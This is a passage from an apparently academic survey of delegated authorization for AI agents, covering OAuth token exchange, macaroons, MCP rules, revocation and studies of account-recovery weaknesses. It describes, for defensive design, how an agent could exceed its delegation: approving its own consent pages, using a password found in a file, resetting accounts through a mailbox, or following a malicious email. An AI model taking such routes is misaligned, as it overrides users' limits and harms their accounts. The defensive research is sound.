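Checking AIP's signatures takes too little time to be an obstacle. For a single delegation, AIP can use an ordinary signed token of 356 bytes, which Prakash's program verified in 0.049 milliseconds in Rust and 0.189 in Python. The holder cannot narrow this kind of token, so a longer chain needs the Biscuit form. Each further block adds 340 to 380 bytes, and verification still took less than a millisecond with five delegations. In ten runs in which one agent passed work to another, both using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, AIP took 2.35 milliseconds out of an average of 2,749, or 0.086 per cent. The web-request tests ran on a single machine, so they leave out the delays of a real network.

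Prakash also made 600 attempts to misuse tokens, 100 for each of six attacks, and AIP rejected them all. This is good evidence that the program follows its own rules but weak evidence about security in general, because repeating a fixed check 100 times adds little to running it once. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the six attacks but missed excessive delegation and empty reasons, because it had no rule about either.

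#### Long chains and revocation

In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) state that each delegation in a chain of agents must narrow the permitted actions, so that no sub-agent accumulates powers the original person did not authorize. They find no deployed standard for verifying a chain of several delegations. Biscuit and AIP show that such a standard is technically possible, but a service has to adopt one before an agent can benefit.

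A token that can be narrowed without contacting the issuer is harder to cancel. South calls revocation in these systems largely unsolved. If a user withdraws her agent's access, sub-agents may already hold tokens that the issuer has no record of. With a macaroon, the issuing service could refuse the original identifier, which every narrower copy still carries, but any other service that accepts the token would also need to be notified. Token exchange avoids this problem because an authorization server issues every narrower token, but this adds a delay at each step.

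South discusses protocols that would let providers notify each other when access is withdrawn, and suggests limiting a credential to a fixed number of uses to limit the damage if revocation comes late. The service would have to count the uses itself, because every copy of a token shows the same limit. AIP relies on tokens that last less than an hour. An agent can do a lot in that time, so short lifetimes work best when the token already has narrow permissions.

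### Checking relationships at the time of the request

A token records the permissions someone chose when issuing or narrowing it. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) instead stores delegations in a graph that the service consults at each request. The graph records who may view each folder, which user has delegated to which agent, and where each agent is currently working. An agent may delegate to another agent, and any delegation can carry a condition such as an expiry time or a location.

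In their example, Bob delegates to an agent for one hour. The agent starts a session in the engineering department's area, which contains a folder that Bob may view. The agent may view the folder too, because it has Bob's delegation and an active session in that area. If the hour ends or somebody removes the session from the area, the agent loses access at the next check, and nobody has to find and cancel a token. This is another form of the intersection rule, with the working area as one of the limits.

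Ibrahim and Li prove that their system lets an agent perform an operation only if some human has the right to perform it, an unbroken chain of valid delegations leads from that human to the agent, and the agent has an active session in a suitable area. The proof works because agents are a new type of principal that appears in none of the existing permissions, so an agent can gain access only through the rule that requires both delegation and a session. Adding this rule doesn't change any human's permissions.

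The theorem requires only that *some* human has the right, and that human need not be the one the agent is working for. Suppose Alice and Bob both delegate to the same agent, and only Bob may view a folder. In Ibrahim and Li's printed schema, a session records which agent is running but not which user it is working for. If Alice starts the agent in the area that contains the folder, the theorem's conditions hold and the agent may open the folder during her task. This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy. The compound principals of Abadi and colleagues would distinguish "the agent for Alice" from "the agent for Bob", and recording the user in the session could do the same.

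Keeping the graph up to date takes longer than checking a signature, but not much longer. Ibrahim and Li tested synthetic versions of a document store and a workplace chat service, with up to about 786,000 stored relationships. The median check stayed under 7 milliseconds and took at most about a third longer than without agents. The mean time more than doubled in the largest cases, which means a minority of checks became much slower.

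#### Which of two permissions is the smaller?

All these schemes are designed so that a delegated credential allows no more than the one it came from. This requirement is clear only if there is a way to tell which of two permissions allows less. That is often easy when permissions are defined by location, since a document lies inside a folder and a folder inside a workspace. Ibrahim and Li concede that scopes have no general ordering and that each domain has to supply its own.

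The count of 40 permissions treats "write" and "delete" as separate, but an agent that can write to a file may be able to erase its contents. Unless the service keeps old versions, the user then loses the file even though the company's ceiling excludes "delete". Similarly, an agent that can forward any message to an address it controls can read the whole mailbox, although permission to forward a message looks narrower than permission to read the mailbox. A signature chain doesn't prevent these mistakes, because it enforces whatever ordering of permissions its designers chose.

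### Where the guarantees stop

A credential can correctly enforce a restriction that is too loose for the task. Zhou and Zhang consider an agent that has to prepare a report from approved records. It can process them locally, or it can collect a wider set of data and send it to an outside analysis service. Every permission in the second plan may be necessary for that plan, so a system that grants only what the plan needs would still grant too much for the task. Zhou and Zhang propose comparing plans before granting the permissions for one. The agent would first get limited access to explore, then look for an adequate plan within its existing permissions, and ask the user only if it found none. This is sensible, but somebody has to judge whether the narrower plan is good enough. If the model makes that judgement, the choice of restriction is only as reliable as the model, although the credential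 still stops the agent from exceeding whatever limit is chosen.

A correct restriction may also get lost on the way to the service. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user allows her agent to send one summary to Alice. The system that issues the credential can't express this limit, so it grants a general permission to send mail. Every component follows its own rules, yet the mail service accepts the credential and lets the agent send the summary to Bob. Zhou and Zhang suggest that each tool come with a description of everything it can affect, including who may receive data, so that a program in front of the service can compare a request with what the user approved. These descriptions must be complete and kept up to date as the tool changes.

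AIP requires a service to reject a token whose rules are too advanced for it to evaluate, rather than ignore those rules. This keeps the restriction intact but stops the agent from using the service, which gives the user a reason to issue a broader token. Prakash also assumes that the service carries out its checks honestly, since a service that skips them can accept any request, however narrow the token.

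Permissions that are harmless separately can do harm together. Narrowing gives some protection, because if every sub-agent's permissions are a subset of its parent's, the sub-agents together have no permission that the parent lacked. But the parent may already have a harmful combination, such as reading mail and opening web pages, which together are enough to reset a password. Splitting these permissions between two sub-agents helps only if they cannot pass the reset link between them. AIP does not stop sub-agents from cooperating in this way, though its record of delegations may help an investigator afterwards.

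The subset argument does not cover quantities. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that may buy one item and delegates to two others, each of which may also buy one. Together, the helpers can buy two items without either exceeding its limit. AIP's budgets have this weakness by design, because each budget limits only one token and the service does not add up spending across tokens. An agent with a 100-cent budget could give each of three helpers a 100-cent budget, and all three tokens would be valid.

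Zhou and Zhang propose a shared record in which an agent reserves part of the limit before it acts. Checking what remains and reserving it must happen in a single step, or two agents could both claim the last item. For combinations of actions, they point to Bounded Agents, a system that keeps a history of each session and rejects combinations that its rules prohibit. Its guarantee assumes that the system decides on one action at a time and that the rules are adequate, so someone still has to anticipate which combinations are dangerous. Both methods lose some of the convenience of macaroons and Biscuit, because agents can no longer narrow and use their tokens independently of a central record.

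The hardest case for narrowing is a readable file that contains another credential. Suppose the invoices folder holds a text file with the password to the company's accounting service. The sub-agent has only one of the original 40 permissions, but that permission allows it to read the file. If it can also open web pages, it can log in to the accounting service and pay a bill. The macaroon's caveats still hold, but they only restrict access to the file service, and the accounting service never receives the macaroon. The procedure for effective authority adds the accounting account to the agent's list as soon as the agent has the password.

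One approach is to keep credentials away from agents. Zhou and Zhang describe systems in which a separate program holds the credentials, gets the user's approval for a specific operation, and performs it. The agent never has a password or token it could use for anything else. This works well for credentials that people set up for the agent, but it doesn't stop the agent from using a password that an employee pasted into a file years ago.

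A stronger reply is to control every request the agent sends, whatever credential comes with it. Ibrahim and Li argue that a malicious document cannot extend an agent's permissions as long as each attempted access passes through a checkpoint that consults the delegation graph. Such a checkpoint would refuse the login to the accounting service because nobody had delegated that access, even though the password was correct. Zhou and Zhang survey tools that could provide part of this control, including one that intercepts a browser's web requests. The checkpoint must also cover the agent's written answers, because a stranger who receives the password in a reply can log in from his own computer.

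## What the technical standards let a token say

In the formal models, an agent's credential names the user and the agent separately and carries limits a service can check. Whether an agent can get such a credential depends largely on what an OAuth token can contain. Most of the relevant fields in the OAuth standards, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), are optional, so services may implement much less than the standards allow.

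### From consent to token

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July revision of the rules for connecting agents to tools, sets out a current version of OAuth's consent flow. Suppose an agent needs to read invoices that its user keeps at a file service:

1. The agent's software requests the invoices without a token. The file server refuses, and its reply gives the scope that the request needs and a way to find the authorization server.
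2. The software generates a random secret and opens the user's browser at the authorization server. Its request contains the scope, the address of the file server and a hash of the secret, which is a fingerprint that nobody can feasibly turn back into the secret.
3. The user logs in, if she has not already done so, and approves or refuses the request.
4. The authorization server returns the browser to the agent's software with a short-lived code. It should also include its own name, which the software compares with the name it recorded before opening the browser.
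5. The software sends the code and the secret to the authorization server, which checks the secret against the hash and issues an access token, sometimes with a refresh token.
6. The software attaches the access token to every request. The file server accepts the token only if the authorization server issued it for this particular file server.

The agent never learns the user's password, and someone who intercepts the code cannot redeem it without the secret. But the flow relies on the user giving approval herself, and an agent in her browser may be able to click "Approve" if she is already logged in at the authorization server. *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) warns that a click no longer proves human consent and recommends a form of approval that an agent can't fake, such as a fingerprint or a confirmation on a phone. Without one, an agent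 could turn a borrowed session into a refresh token that keeps working after the user logs out.

Even when a user really does click to approve a request, they may not know what it is for. In an example from Chen and colleagues, Alice tells her assistant on Monday to plan a picnic. By Tuesday afternoon it has chosen a park, and it asks for permission to book it and write to her calendar. The consent page lists two scopes but does not mention the picnic, the park or the fee. Alice can't easily distinguish the request from phishing, and she can only approve or refuse. OAuth has no standard way to carry the reason for a request from the agent to the consent page, because its designers expected users to approve requests they had just started themselves.

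### Naming the user and the agent

In the token exchange standard by Jones and colleagues, the agent sends the authorization server a subject token representing the user and may add an actor token representing itself. It can also name the service it wants to use and the scope it needs. If the server approves the request, it issues a new token.

Suppose Maria's office agent asks a summary agent to summarize her invoices. The summary agent's token could contain these fields:

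```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "file-service",
  "sub": "maria",
  "scope": "invoices.read",
  "exp": 1791363600,
  "act": {
    "sub": "summary-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "office-agent" }
  }
}
```

The company's login system ("iss") issued the token for the file service ("aud"). The token expires at the time in "exp", given in seconds since the start of 1970. Maria is the subject. The outer "act" field names the current actor, the summary agent. A second "act" field nested inside it names the office agent, which acted earlier, and a longer chain would add further nested fields.

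Jones and colleagues allow the file service to base its decision only on the token's top-level fields and the current actor. The nested actors are informational. The file service may therefore refuse the summary agent, but it may not refuse the request because the office agent handled it earlier. By contrast, the logic of Abadi and colleagues lets a server trust a long chain less than a short one. Under the OAuth rule, the authorization server makes that judgement and can decline to make the exchange.

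#### Does the chain get lost?

Tokens that follow the exchange standard can record such a chain, as the example above does, and the standard explicitly provides for nesting. Otsuka and colleagues write that OAuth 2.0 lacks multi-hop chaining, and Chen and colleagues write that a standard token cannot natively represent a delegation from a user through several agents. Both claims are wrong about what tokens that follow the exchange standard can record.

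The same papers are right about a narrower point, that a service cannot verify the chain. The authorization server may sign the finished token, but the standard does not require the agents to sign their own steps. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, note that the standard has no common rules for preserving, extending or validating the path over several exchanges. It does not specify whether an agent that makes two exchanges in a row should appear once or twice. *OAuth Actor Receipts*, a related proposal, points out that a service that sees a chain still depends on the latest issuer to have preserved it faithfully. If an authorization server dropped the office agent from Maria's token, the token would still be valid, and the file service could not detect the omission.

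#### What an exchange does not guarantee

Exchange can narrow a token's permissions, but the standard does not require it to. The authorization server also decides whether the new token names the agent. If the token names only Maria, the agent impersonates her.

A token can grant more access than intended when one request lists several scopes and services. Jones and colleagues explain that such a request covers every listed scope at every listed service. Suppose a reporting agent needs to read files and send mail. If it asks for "read" and "send" at both services in one token, it requests four combinations, including reading mail. If the mail service recognizes the "read" scope, the agent can then see password reset links. Using two separate tokens would avoid this.

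Cancelling the original token does not cancel the new one unless the system's operators have added that feature. The new token in the standard's example lasts one minute, which limits how long it can outlast a cancelled original. The standard also lets an authorization server accept exchange requests from programs that have not identified themselves, but it warns that anyone with a stolen token could then trade it for others.

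### Permission for one payment

A scope such as "payments" is either present or absent. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023) adds structured permissions. Chen and colleagues give an example much like this one:

```json
{
  "type": "payment",
  "amount": "50",
  "currency": "USD",
  "recipient": "City Parks"
}
```

The consent page can show the user these details, and the payment service can refuse a payment of 60 dollars or one to somebody else. But both the authorization server and the payment service have to understand the type "payment". The standard defines the general format, and each industry or company defines the types.

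Chen and colleagues identify timing as the main difficulty for agents. Alice's assistant doesn't know the price of the picnic spot when it starts, so it can't request permission for the exact amount. They suggest letting a user approve a budget, such as 100 dollars for picnic supplies, and having the authorization server check later requests against it. They present this as a future development, but the standard leaves the fields of each type open, so a payment service could already define a field for a maximum amount. Like the budgets in the Agent Identity Protocol, this maximum would apply to each token separately, so several agents could together exceed it.

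Permission to pay up to 100 dollars is also not evidence that the user agreed to a particular purchase. The Agent Payments Protocol, a Google design that South describes, uses one signed record, the "intent mandate", for the user's instruction and another, the "cart mandate", for her approval of a specific purchase. For tasks she has authorized in advance, the agent can produce the cart mandate itself if the purchase meets her conditions. The records then show what she asked for, but not that she ever saw what the agent bought.

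### Protecting a token from thieves

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) ties a token to a cryptographic key. The agent's software creates a pair of keys and proves to the authorization server that it has the private one. The server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. With each request, the software signs a short statement of the address, the type of request and the time, and the service checks the signature against the fingerprint. A thief who copies the token from a log cannot use it without the private key.

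This hinders theft, but it doesn't hinder misuse by the rightful holder or reduce what the token allows. If a malicious email persuades the agent to forward the user's invoices, the agent signs that request with the correct key. Chen and colleagues also observe that the method proves who holds the authority but not whether a specific action is legitimate.

Agents also make the method less convenient. Each short-lived helper with its own key needs its own token, which usually requires another request to the authorization server. An agent can avoid the delay of these requests by sharing one private key among its helpers, but then an attacker who breaks into any of them can sign requests with it.

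### Asking for a stronger or fresher login

A service may accept a week-old password login for reading invoices but require a stronger or more recent login before it changes a bank account number. *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (Bertocci and Campbell, 2023) lets the service refuse a valid token because the login behind it was too weak or too old. The refusal specifies the required kind of login, its maximum age, or both. The agent's software sends the user back to the authorization server, where she logs in again, perhaps with her security key. The new token records the kind and time of that login, and the service checks them before it proceeds.

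This login requirement can stop an agent that has only a token from an ordinary login. But the agent then receives the new token, which proves a fresh login rather than consent to one action. For example, a user might touch her key so that her agent can correct a delivery address. If the token's scope also covers the recovery address, the agent may be able to change that too while the login still counts as fresh. A service can prevent this by combining the login requirement with a permission for a single change.

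The Model Context Protocol's "step-up authorization" is different from step-up authentication, despite the similar name. It lets an agent ask for more scopes, which extends what the agent may do, while step-up authentication strengthens the proof of who the user is.

### How the user logged in, or got back in

OpenID Connect, the login protocol built on OAuth, has optional fields for the strength of the login, the methods the user logged in with and the time of the login. Access tokens can carry the same information. A service that receives it can distinguish a password login from a security key login, provided the service trusts the issuer and they agree on what the values mean.

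None of these fields records account recovery. Suppose an intruder resets the password of someone's mail account, logs in and uses "sign in with" that account at a shop. The token can correctly show a password login one minute earlier. A shop that asks only for a recent login will accept it, and will treat it as stronger evidence than the real owner's login from last week. The shop is better protected if it requires a method that the reset leaves in place, such as a security key.

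Information about a recovery can be sent separately. South describes the Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID protocol for reporting security events from one provider to another. One set of events defined for it includes the start of an account recovery, so the mail provider could warn the shop. The two companies must set up this connection beforehand, and the shop must decide how to respond.

The fourth revision of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines*, SP 800-63-4, forbids services to send login codes by email, because a password alone may open the mailbox and an attacker may intercept or reroute the message. It does allow a service to send an account recovery code to an email address it has validated, and that code may remain valid for up to 24 hours, compared with ten minutes for one sent by text message. The emailed code can be enough to recover an account that supports only single-factor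 login, such as with a password. If the account supports two-factor login, the user also needs a recovery code from a different kind of source, an authenticator still registered to the account, or a repeat of the original identity check.

An agent with access to a mailbox could therefore recover a password-only account at a service that follows every NIST rule. It normally couldn't recover a two-factor account unless the user had saved her backup codes in the mailbox. NIST requires services to notify users of a recovery, but the notice helps little if it goes only to a mailbox where the agent can delete it. The guidelines apply to the online services of US federal agencies, and other organizations choose whether to follow them.

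### The current rules for connecting agents to tools

Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol. Tool servers that agents reach over the web should follow the OAuth rules if they support authorization. A server that runs on the user's computer and communicates directly with the agent's software should take its credentials from the environment, meaning the settings the computer supplies when the program starts. Such a credential may be a long-lived key that was never described on a consent page.

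The strictest rules concern which service a token is valid for. The agent's software must name the tool server when it requests a token, and the server must reject tokens meant for any other service. The Model Context Protocol also explicitly forbids "token passthrough", in which the server forwards the agent's token to another service. Suppose the file server keeps its documents with a separate storage company. If it forwarded Maria's token, the storage company could mistake the server's request for one from her agent. If it accepted tokens meant for other services, someone who obtained a token for her calendar could use it to read her files.

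The file server therefore needs a different credential for the storage company. Token exchange could provide one that still names Maria, but South reported in 2025 that the protocol had not fully standardized this second connection and that many servers used their own solutions. Like Hardy's compiler, a server that connects to the storage company with one powerful key for all its users has to work out for itself whose files each request may touch.

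Under the Model Context Protocol changes of July 2026, the agent's software must not identify itself to one authorization server with credentials from another. If a tool server switches to a new authorization server, the software must register again.

Permissions tend to accumulate. Software should start with the scopes it needs, but when a tool server reports that a request needs another scope, the software adds it to those it asked for before. An agent that begins by reading files and later needs to write one will hold a token for both. This rule spares the user repeated consent pages, but the agent may still be able to write files long after it has finished the only task that required it.

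Otsuka and colleagues criticize the protocol for lacking authentication for each tool, which lets an agent with access to a server use everything the server offers. This criticism is fair for a server that checks only whether a token is valid. The July rules let a server demand a particular scope for a particular operation, and even choose the scope based on the details of the request, but they do not require servers to divide their tools this way.

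The July revision also discourages an older method of registration in which any program could sign itself up. South had objected that this produced large numbers of anonymous clients with no accountable owner. The preferred method identifies a program by the web address of its published description. Descope, a company that sells login software, reports that authorization otherwise stayed mostly the same, but that Enterprise-Managed Authorization appeared in an official revision for the first time. This feature lets a company control, through its login system, which tools its employees' agents may connect to, instead of leaving each employee to approve them. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) explains that the relationships among the parties need attention because one connection can involve a user, a host program, several clients and servers, and more than one organization.

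### Proposals in progress

Anyone may submit a draft to the IETF, and a draft expires after six months unless its authors renew it. Most documents written specifically about agents are still drafts from individuals, not standards. One of these, Chen and colleagues' analysis from August 2026, describes eleven situations, from a home hub that makes coffee to a security agent that locks out a compromised employee. It lists what OAuth lacks in each but doesn't propose a solution.

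Other drafts work on the actor chain:

- Prasad and colleagues define six profiles for it. The profiles differ in how much of the chain a service may see and in whether the chain is merely declared or also verified. They addressed their April version to an IETF group on credentials and the June version to the OAuth group.
- McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes one form of the actor field for several types of token, with a way to classify actors. A service could then tell that "summary-agent" is an AI agent and not another kind of program, which the field's present definition does not reveal.
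- *OAuth Actor Receipts* would add independently signed evidence of earlier steps, so that a service need not rely on the latest issuer's account of them.

The OAuth working group backs two more general documents. One describes how to carry a user's identity and permissions from one organization to another, and the other describes how to carry them between programs within a single trusted system. Chen and colleagues find both useful but insufficient for agents. The method for crossing between organizations requires trust between their authorization servers to be set up in advance, which won't have happened when a purchasing agent has just discovered a supplier.

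Web Bot Auth, an IETF proposal, would let providers sign each web request made by their agents that click through web pages. South compares it to a passport. A shop could distinguish a known agent from an anonymous bot, but the signature would not show that the user had allowed the agent to buy anything.

#### A token signed by the user

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more complete credential with three parts. An ID token from the login provider describes the user, as in an ordinary login. An agent-ID token identifies the agent and may describe its abilities and limitations. A delegation token refers to the other two and contains the limits on what the agent may do, along with conditions such as an expiry time or an address where a service can check whether the user has withdrawn the token.

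The user first logs in to the provider and registers her agent there. She then signs the delegation token herself, whereas in token exchange the authorization server issues the combined token. A service that trusts the provider can check that the user and agent are genuine, that she authorized this agent, and that the request falls within the limits. Her signature is stronger evidence of her decision than an entry the issuer made. But every user then needs a signing key, a way to recover it, and software that shows her accurately what she is signing. If an agent can use the key, the signature no longer shows that she made the decision.

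To limit what an agent may do, South and colleagues prefer rules about resources, such as folders and databases, to rules about tasks. Ordinary software can enforce "this folder is read-only" more easily than "help with the report". They would let a user write her wishes in plain language, have a language model translate them into formal rules, and ask her to check the result. In their example, she allows access to a project's directories but not to financial folders, and the model lists which folders the agent may and may not open. If she overlooked a mistranslation, software would enforce the wrong rule. South and colleagues leave the reliability of such translations to future work.

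They argue for formal rules because these still hold if someone tricks the agent. But a rule protects only the resource it covers, so permission to read a mailbox would still expose the password reset links in it.

### Three designs and where each works best

An agent can inherit the user's access, act under a visible and narrower delegation, or have its own account. Each has a good case.

Inherited access has advantages for a short task that the user watches. It works wherever the user can log in, including at services that offer no tokens. The agent can deal with an unexpected step without requesting another scope. Nobody has to create another credential or remember to cancel it, and if the user loses access to a folder, so does the agent.

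Delegation lets the service identify both the user and the agent and apply different limits to each. A user could keep full access to a research database while her agent can download only 100 papers an hour. The intersection rule can keep the agent's access narrower than hers.

An agent with its own account can serve a team and keep working after the employee who set it up leaves. South describes a draft extension to SCIM, the standard companies use to create and remove user accounts automatically. The extension would give agents their own entries, with owners and group memberships.

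#### Who did it?

Inherited access leaves the poorest record of who acted. Chen and colleagues describe Charlie, whose agent uses his subscription to download hundreds of papers. The downloads look like an attack, so the database locks his account, and both he and the agent lose access. A delegation token could have identified the agent, allowing the database to slow the agent's downloads without restricting Charlie. This works only if the database reads the token's actor field, which identifies the agent, and copies it into its logs.

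An agent's own account separates its actions from everyone else's, but it does not show who asked for them. If five colleagues share an agent and it deletes a file, the log may identify only the agent. The company needs either a separate record of the instructions or tokens that name both the agent and the colleague.

#### Can the user take it back?

Logging out to withdraw inherited access also interrupts the user's own work. Delegated access can, in principle, be withdrawn more precisely. OAuth's revocation standard recommends that cancelling a refresh token should also cancel the access tokens from the same grant, so Chen and colleagues are slightly too harsh when they say it cancels only one token at a time. They are right that it has no command to cancel everything connected with one task, such as the picnic, or everything a user has approved, and tokens from earlier exchanges may survive.

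Closing an agent's own account is the cleanest way to stop it inside a company, as long as every connected service receives the instruction. Closing the account does not undo what the agent has already shared with others.

#### Can it work while the user is away?

A borrowed session is poorly suited to background work because it may expire or require a new login partway through. A refresh token suits delegated work better, and an agent's own account does not depend on the user's session.

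Both still need a way to ask for approval when something unexpected arises. The OpenID Foundation's standard, Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, sends the request to the user's phone while the agent carries on with other work. The request can include a short message about the action, which would help Alice with her picnic. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that this can keep pace with autonomous agents. South gives the example of an agent that adjusts an advertising budget through hundreds of requests within seconds. No user can consider each one, and anyone who tries will soon approve them by reflex. The user would do better to set a spending limit in advance and keep phone approval for rare, expensive or irreversible actions.

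#### What if the service has only broad scopes?

Delegation loses much of its advantage when the narrowest scope a service offers is "read all mail". The token identifies the agent but still lets it read every password-reset link. A company can put a gateway between the agent and the service. The gateway holds the broad token and passes on only the requests that its finer rules allow. South recommends gateways for older systems that do not recognize agents. The gateway has to be the agent's only route to the service, and few individuals will run one.

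Some services have no authorization server. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, Dana wants an agent on a remote computer to file notes at such a service. Her only practical option is to copy a permanent, all-or-nothing key into the agent's settings, so she can't give it narrower access even if the standards permit it.

When the available scopes are too broad, giving an agent its own account can be better, because ordinary sharing controls can then limit its access. If a document service offers only "access all files", an agent with its own account can still reach only the folders shared with it. Similarly, a user can give the agent a separate mailbox and forward only the messages it needs, so that her password reset links never reach it.

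## Measurements of account recovery on live services

The protection a user gets from giving the agent a separate mailbox depends on how many services would let someone in with an emailed link alone. Several groups of researchers have counted such services by opening accounts at popular sites and then claiming to have forgotten a password or lost a second factor. Other groups asked people how they had set up their own accounts. None of these groups tested an AI agent, so their results show which routes exist but not how often an agent would take one.

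### How many sites accept email alone

In 2017, Li, Wang and Sun went through the 500 most visited websites by hand, as ranked by the traffic-measurement company Alexa (*Email as a Master Key*, 2018). They opened accounts at 245 of them, and 239 of those offered a way to recover an account. Many of the sites left out shared a login system with a site already on the list, as Google's regional sites do. The study also left out most online banks, because they accept only members or people with a local phone number.

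In their introduction, Li and colleagues report that 92.5% of the services relied on email to reset passwords and that access to the mailbox alone was enough at 81.1%. They attribute the gap to two obstacles. An intruder may not know the username, or the site may block a login that looks unusual. Li, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Account Recovery in the Wild and its Security Implications*, a longer version of the study, give detailed counts. The 92.5% does not match any of them, and they reveal a third obstacle, which is that some sites ask for more than email:

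- 232 sites (97.1%) used email in at least one recovery method.
- 213 sites (89.1%) accepted email alone.
- At 201 sites (84.1%), the mailbox also gave away the username, usually because the username was the email address.
- At 194 sites (81.1%), the researchers also found no check on unusual logins.

To look for such checks, they logged in to each site once a day for a week from the same computer. Three weeks later they logged in again, appearing to be in another country with a different browser and operating system. Only 14 of the 239 sites blocked them or asked for more proof. Eight of the 14 were among the 30 most visited sites, so the count probably understates how often users meet these checks.

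The 81.1% is also too high for users who have turned on two-factor login. Thirty-five sites offered it, but Li and colleagues still counted them as vulnerable because all of them left it off by default.

When Li and colleagues returned to the sites in April 2019, 198 of the 239 had not changed their recovery methods. In *The 2FA Illusion*, Wang, Arora and Reiter (2025) examined 50 major sites for shopping, social media, entertainment, finance, travel and email between August and October 2024. One researcher went through every login and reset, and a second repeated the work independently. With two-factor login off, 43 of the 48 sites that used passwords (89.6%) let a user reset the password with email alone, almost the same share as in 2017. The two samples differ too much for an exact comparison, but these results don't suggest that email-only resets were disappearing.

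Recovery by phone became more common. Access to the user's phone number was enough for a reset at 16.7% of sites in the 2017 sample and 60.4% in the 2024 sample. Sites seem to have added the phone as another route while keeping email, which helps users who have lost access to one of the two but also lets an intruder choose which to attack.

### What a second factor changes

In *We've Disabled MFA for You* (2023), Amft, Höltervennhoff and colleagues studied what happens when a user loses a second factor. They reviewed the help pages of 1,303 sites that offer multi-factor login. They then opened accounts at 71 of these sites, turned on multi-factor login and tried to recover the accounts without the second factor. Many sites let them bypass or disable the second factor once they had access to the mailbox. According to Wang and colleagues, the mailbox alone was enough for 37 of the 71 accounts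 (52.1%).

The help pages were often wrong or out of date, so a user cannot rely on them to learn whether access to her mailbox is enough to get into an account. For the same reason, the review of 1,303 sites is better evidence of what sites tell their users than of how their account recovery works.

Wang and colleagues looked for sites where resetting the password undermines two-factor login. They wrote each site's rules as a logical expression, in which ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Suppose a site requires a password *P* and a texted code *S*, so that access takes *P* ∧ *S*. If a texted code is also enough to reset the password, anyone who receives the code can obtain a password too. Replacing *P* with *P* ∨ *S* gives

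(*P* ∨ *S*) ∧ *S* = *S*.

The login page lists two requirements, but the texted code alone is enough to get into the account. An access graph would lead to the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues simplified every site's rules this way with Karnaugh maps, a standard tool for reducing logical expressions.

Thirty-three of the 50 sites offered two-factor login, and only one required it. Even with two-factor login turned on, 18 of the 33 let a user reset the password with email alone. At most of these sites the new password was not enough to log in, because the mailbox doesn't supply the second factor, but at six, email alone opened the account.

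The table shows how many sites a person could enter, including through resets. "Phone" means the person can use the phone's text messages, authenticator app and passkeys. The row for mailbox and text messages comes from combining the rules that Wang and colleagues list, and the other rows are their own counts.

| What the person can use | Two-factor login off (49 sites) | Two-factor login on (33 sites) |
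|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | 44 | 6 |
| Text messages | 31 | 9 |
| Mailbox and password | 48 | 12 |
| Mailbox and text messages | 48 | 25 |
| Phone without mail | 34 | 23 |
| Phone with mail | 48 | 33 |

A second factor reduces the share of sites that an agent able to read only mail could enter from about nine in ten to fewer than one in five. Wang and colleagues call two-factor login an "illusion" at the 12 sites where a single authenticator such as a text message or email is enough, but that is too pessimistic for such an agent. The protection is much weaker against an agent that can also read text messages, for instance on a computer that displays the messages from the user's phone, because it could enter 25 of the 33 sites.

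The researchers made different requests, which may help explain why one study's result was six sites out of 33 and the other's was 37 accounts out of 71. Amft and colleagues tried to get back in without the second factor, while Wang and colleagues claimed only to have forgotten the password and never contacted customer support. An agent that reports a lost phone might therefore get further than the table suggests. The two groups also chose different sites, and some sites may have tightened their rules between the studies.

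### Weaknesses during a recovery

A site may apply different recovery rules to different devices. Rao and Sonkeri (2025) audited 22 popular sites and presented the results in *Lost & Found*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference. They started recoveries both from a device the site already knew and from a new one. They chose the sites from the top 200 of a research ranking, leaving out the 13 most popular, and included only sites that were in English, were free to join and offered multi-factor login.

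All 22 sites had at least one weakness. This result is not necessarily worse than those of the other studies, because the 15 kinds of weakness include missing activity logs and inconsistent alerts as well as ways to take over an account. Rao and Sonkeri do not report how many sites had each kind, so the audit does not show how common each one is.

Some of these failures matter especially for agents. Certain sites skip the second factor when a recovery comes from a trusted device. A stranger would first need access to the user's computer, but an agent in her browser is already on that device. Other sites let a person skip the password change after a recovery, in which case the user's old password keeps working and she has little reason to notice that anyone else got in. If the site also leaves existing sessions open, she also stays logged in.

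Rao and Sonkeri cite a reset link that expires after a week as an example of bad practice. If a user requests such a link on Monday and doesn't use it, an agent she connects to her mailbox on Friday may find that it still works, and would not need to request a reset itself.

### Have passkeys closed the email route?

A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys that replaces a password. The site stores the public key. The user's device keeps the private key and, after checking a fingerprint, face or PIN, uses it to sign a challenge from the site. The signature works only for the genuine site, so a phishing page can't use it. Some passkeys stay on one device, while others sync between devices through a service such as Apple's or Google's.

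*A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns* (2026) lists as a benefit of passkeys that they eliminate the need for credential recovery, since users have nothing to memorize. It also warns that a user loses her passkey if she loses the device it is bound to. She would then need some form of recovery. *Device-Bound vs. Synced Credentials* (2025) concludes more carefully that device-bound passkeys lack easy recovery and that synchronized ones are supposed to reduce the risk of a lockout. However, Wang and colleagues point out that the security of all a user's synchronized passkeys depends on her account with the company that stores them.

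A passkey, like a security key, protects only the normal login if the site keeps its password reset, as the sites that Wang and colleagues tested did. With two-factor login off, a passkey alone was enough to log in at 15 sites, but the rules for those sites show that email alone was also enough to get in at all 15. No site relied only on passkeys, and none used a passkey to authorize a password reset.

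Turning on two-factor login made more difference. Email alone was then enough to get into an account on only one of the 14 sites that supported both passkeys and two-factor login. Ten of the 14 accepted a passkey as a complete two-factor login, and the other four asked for something else as well.

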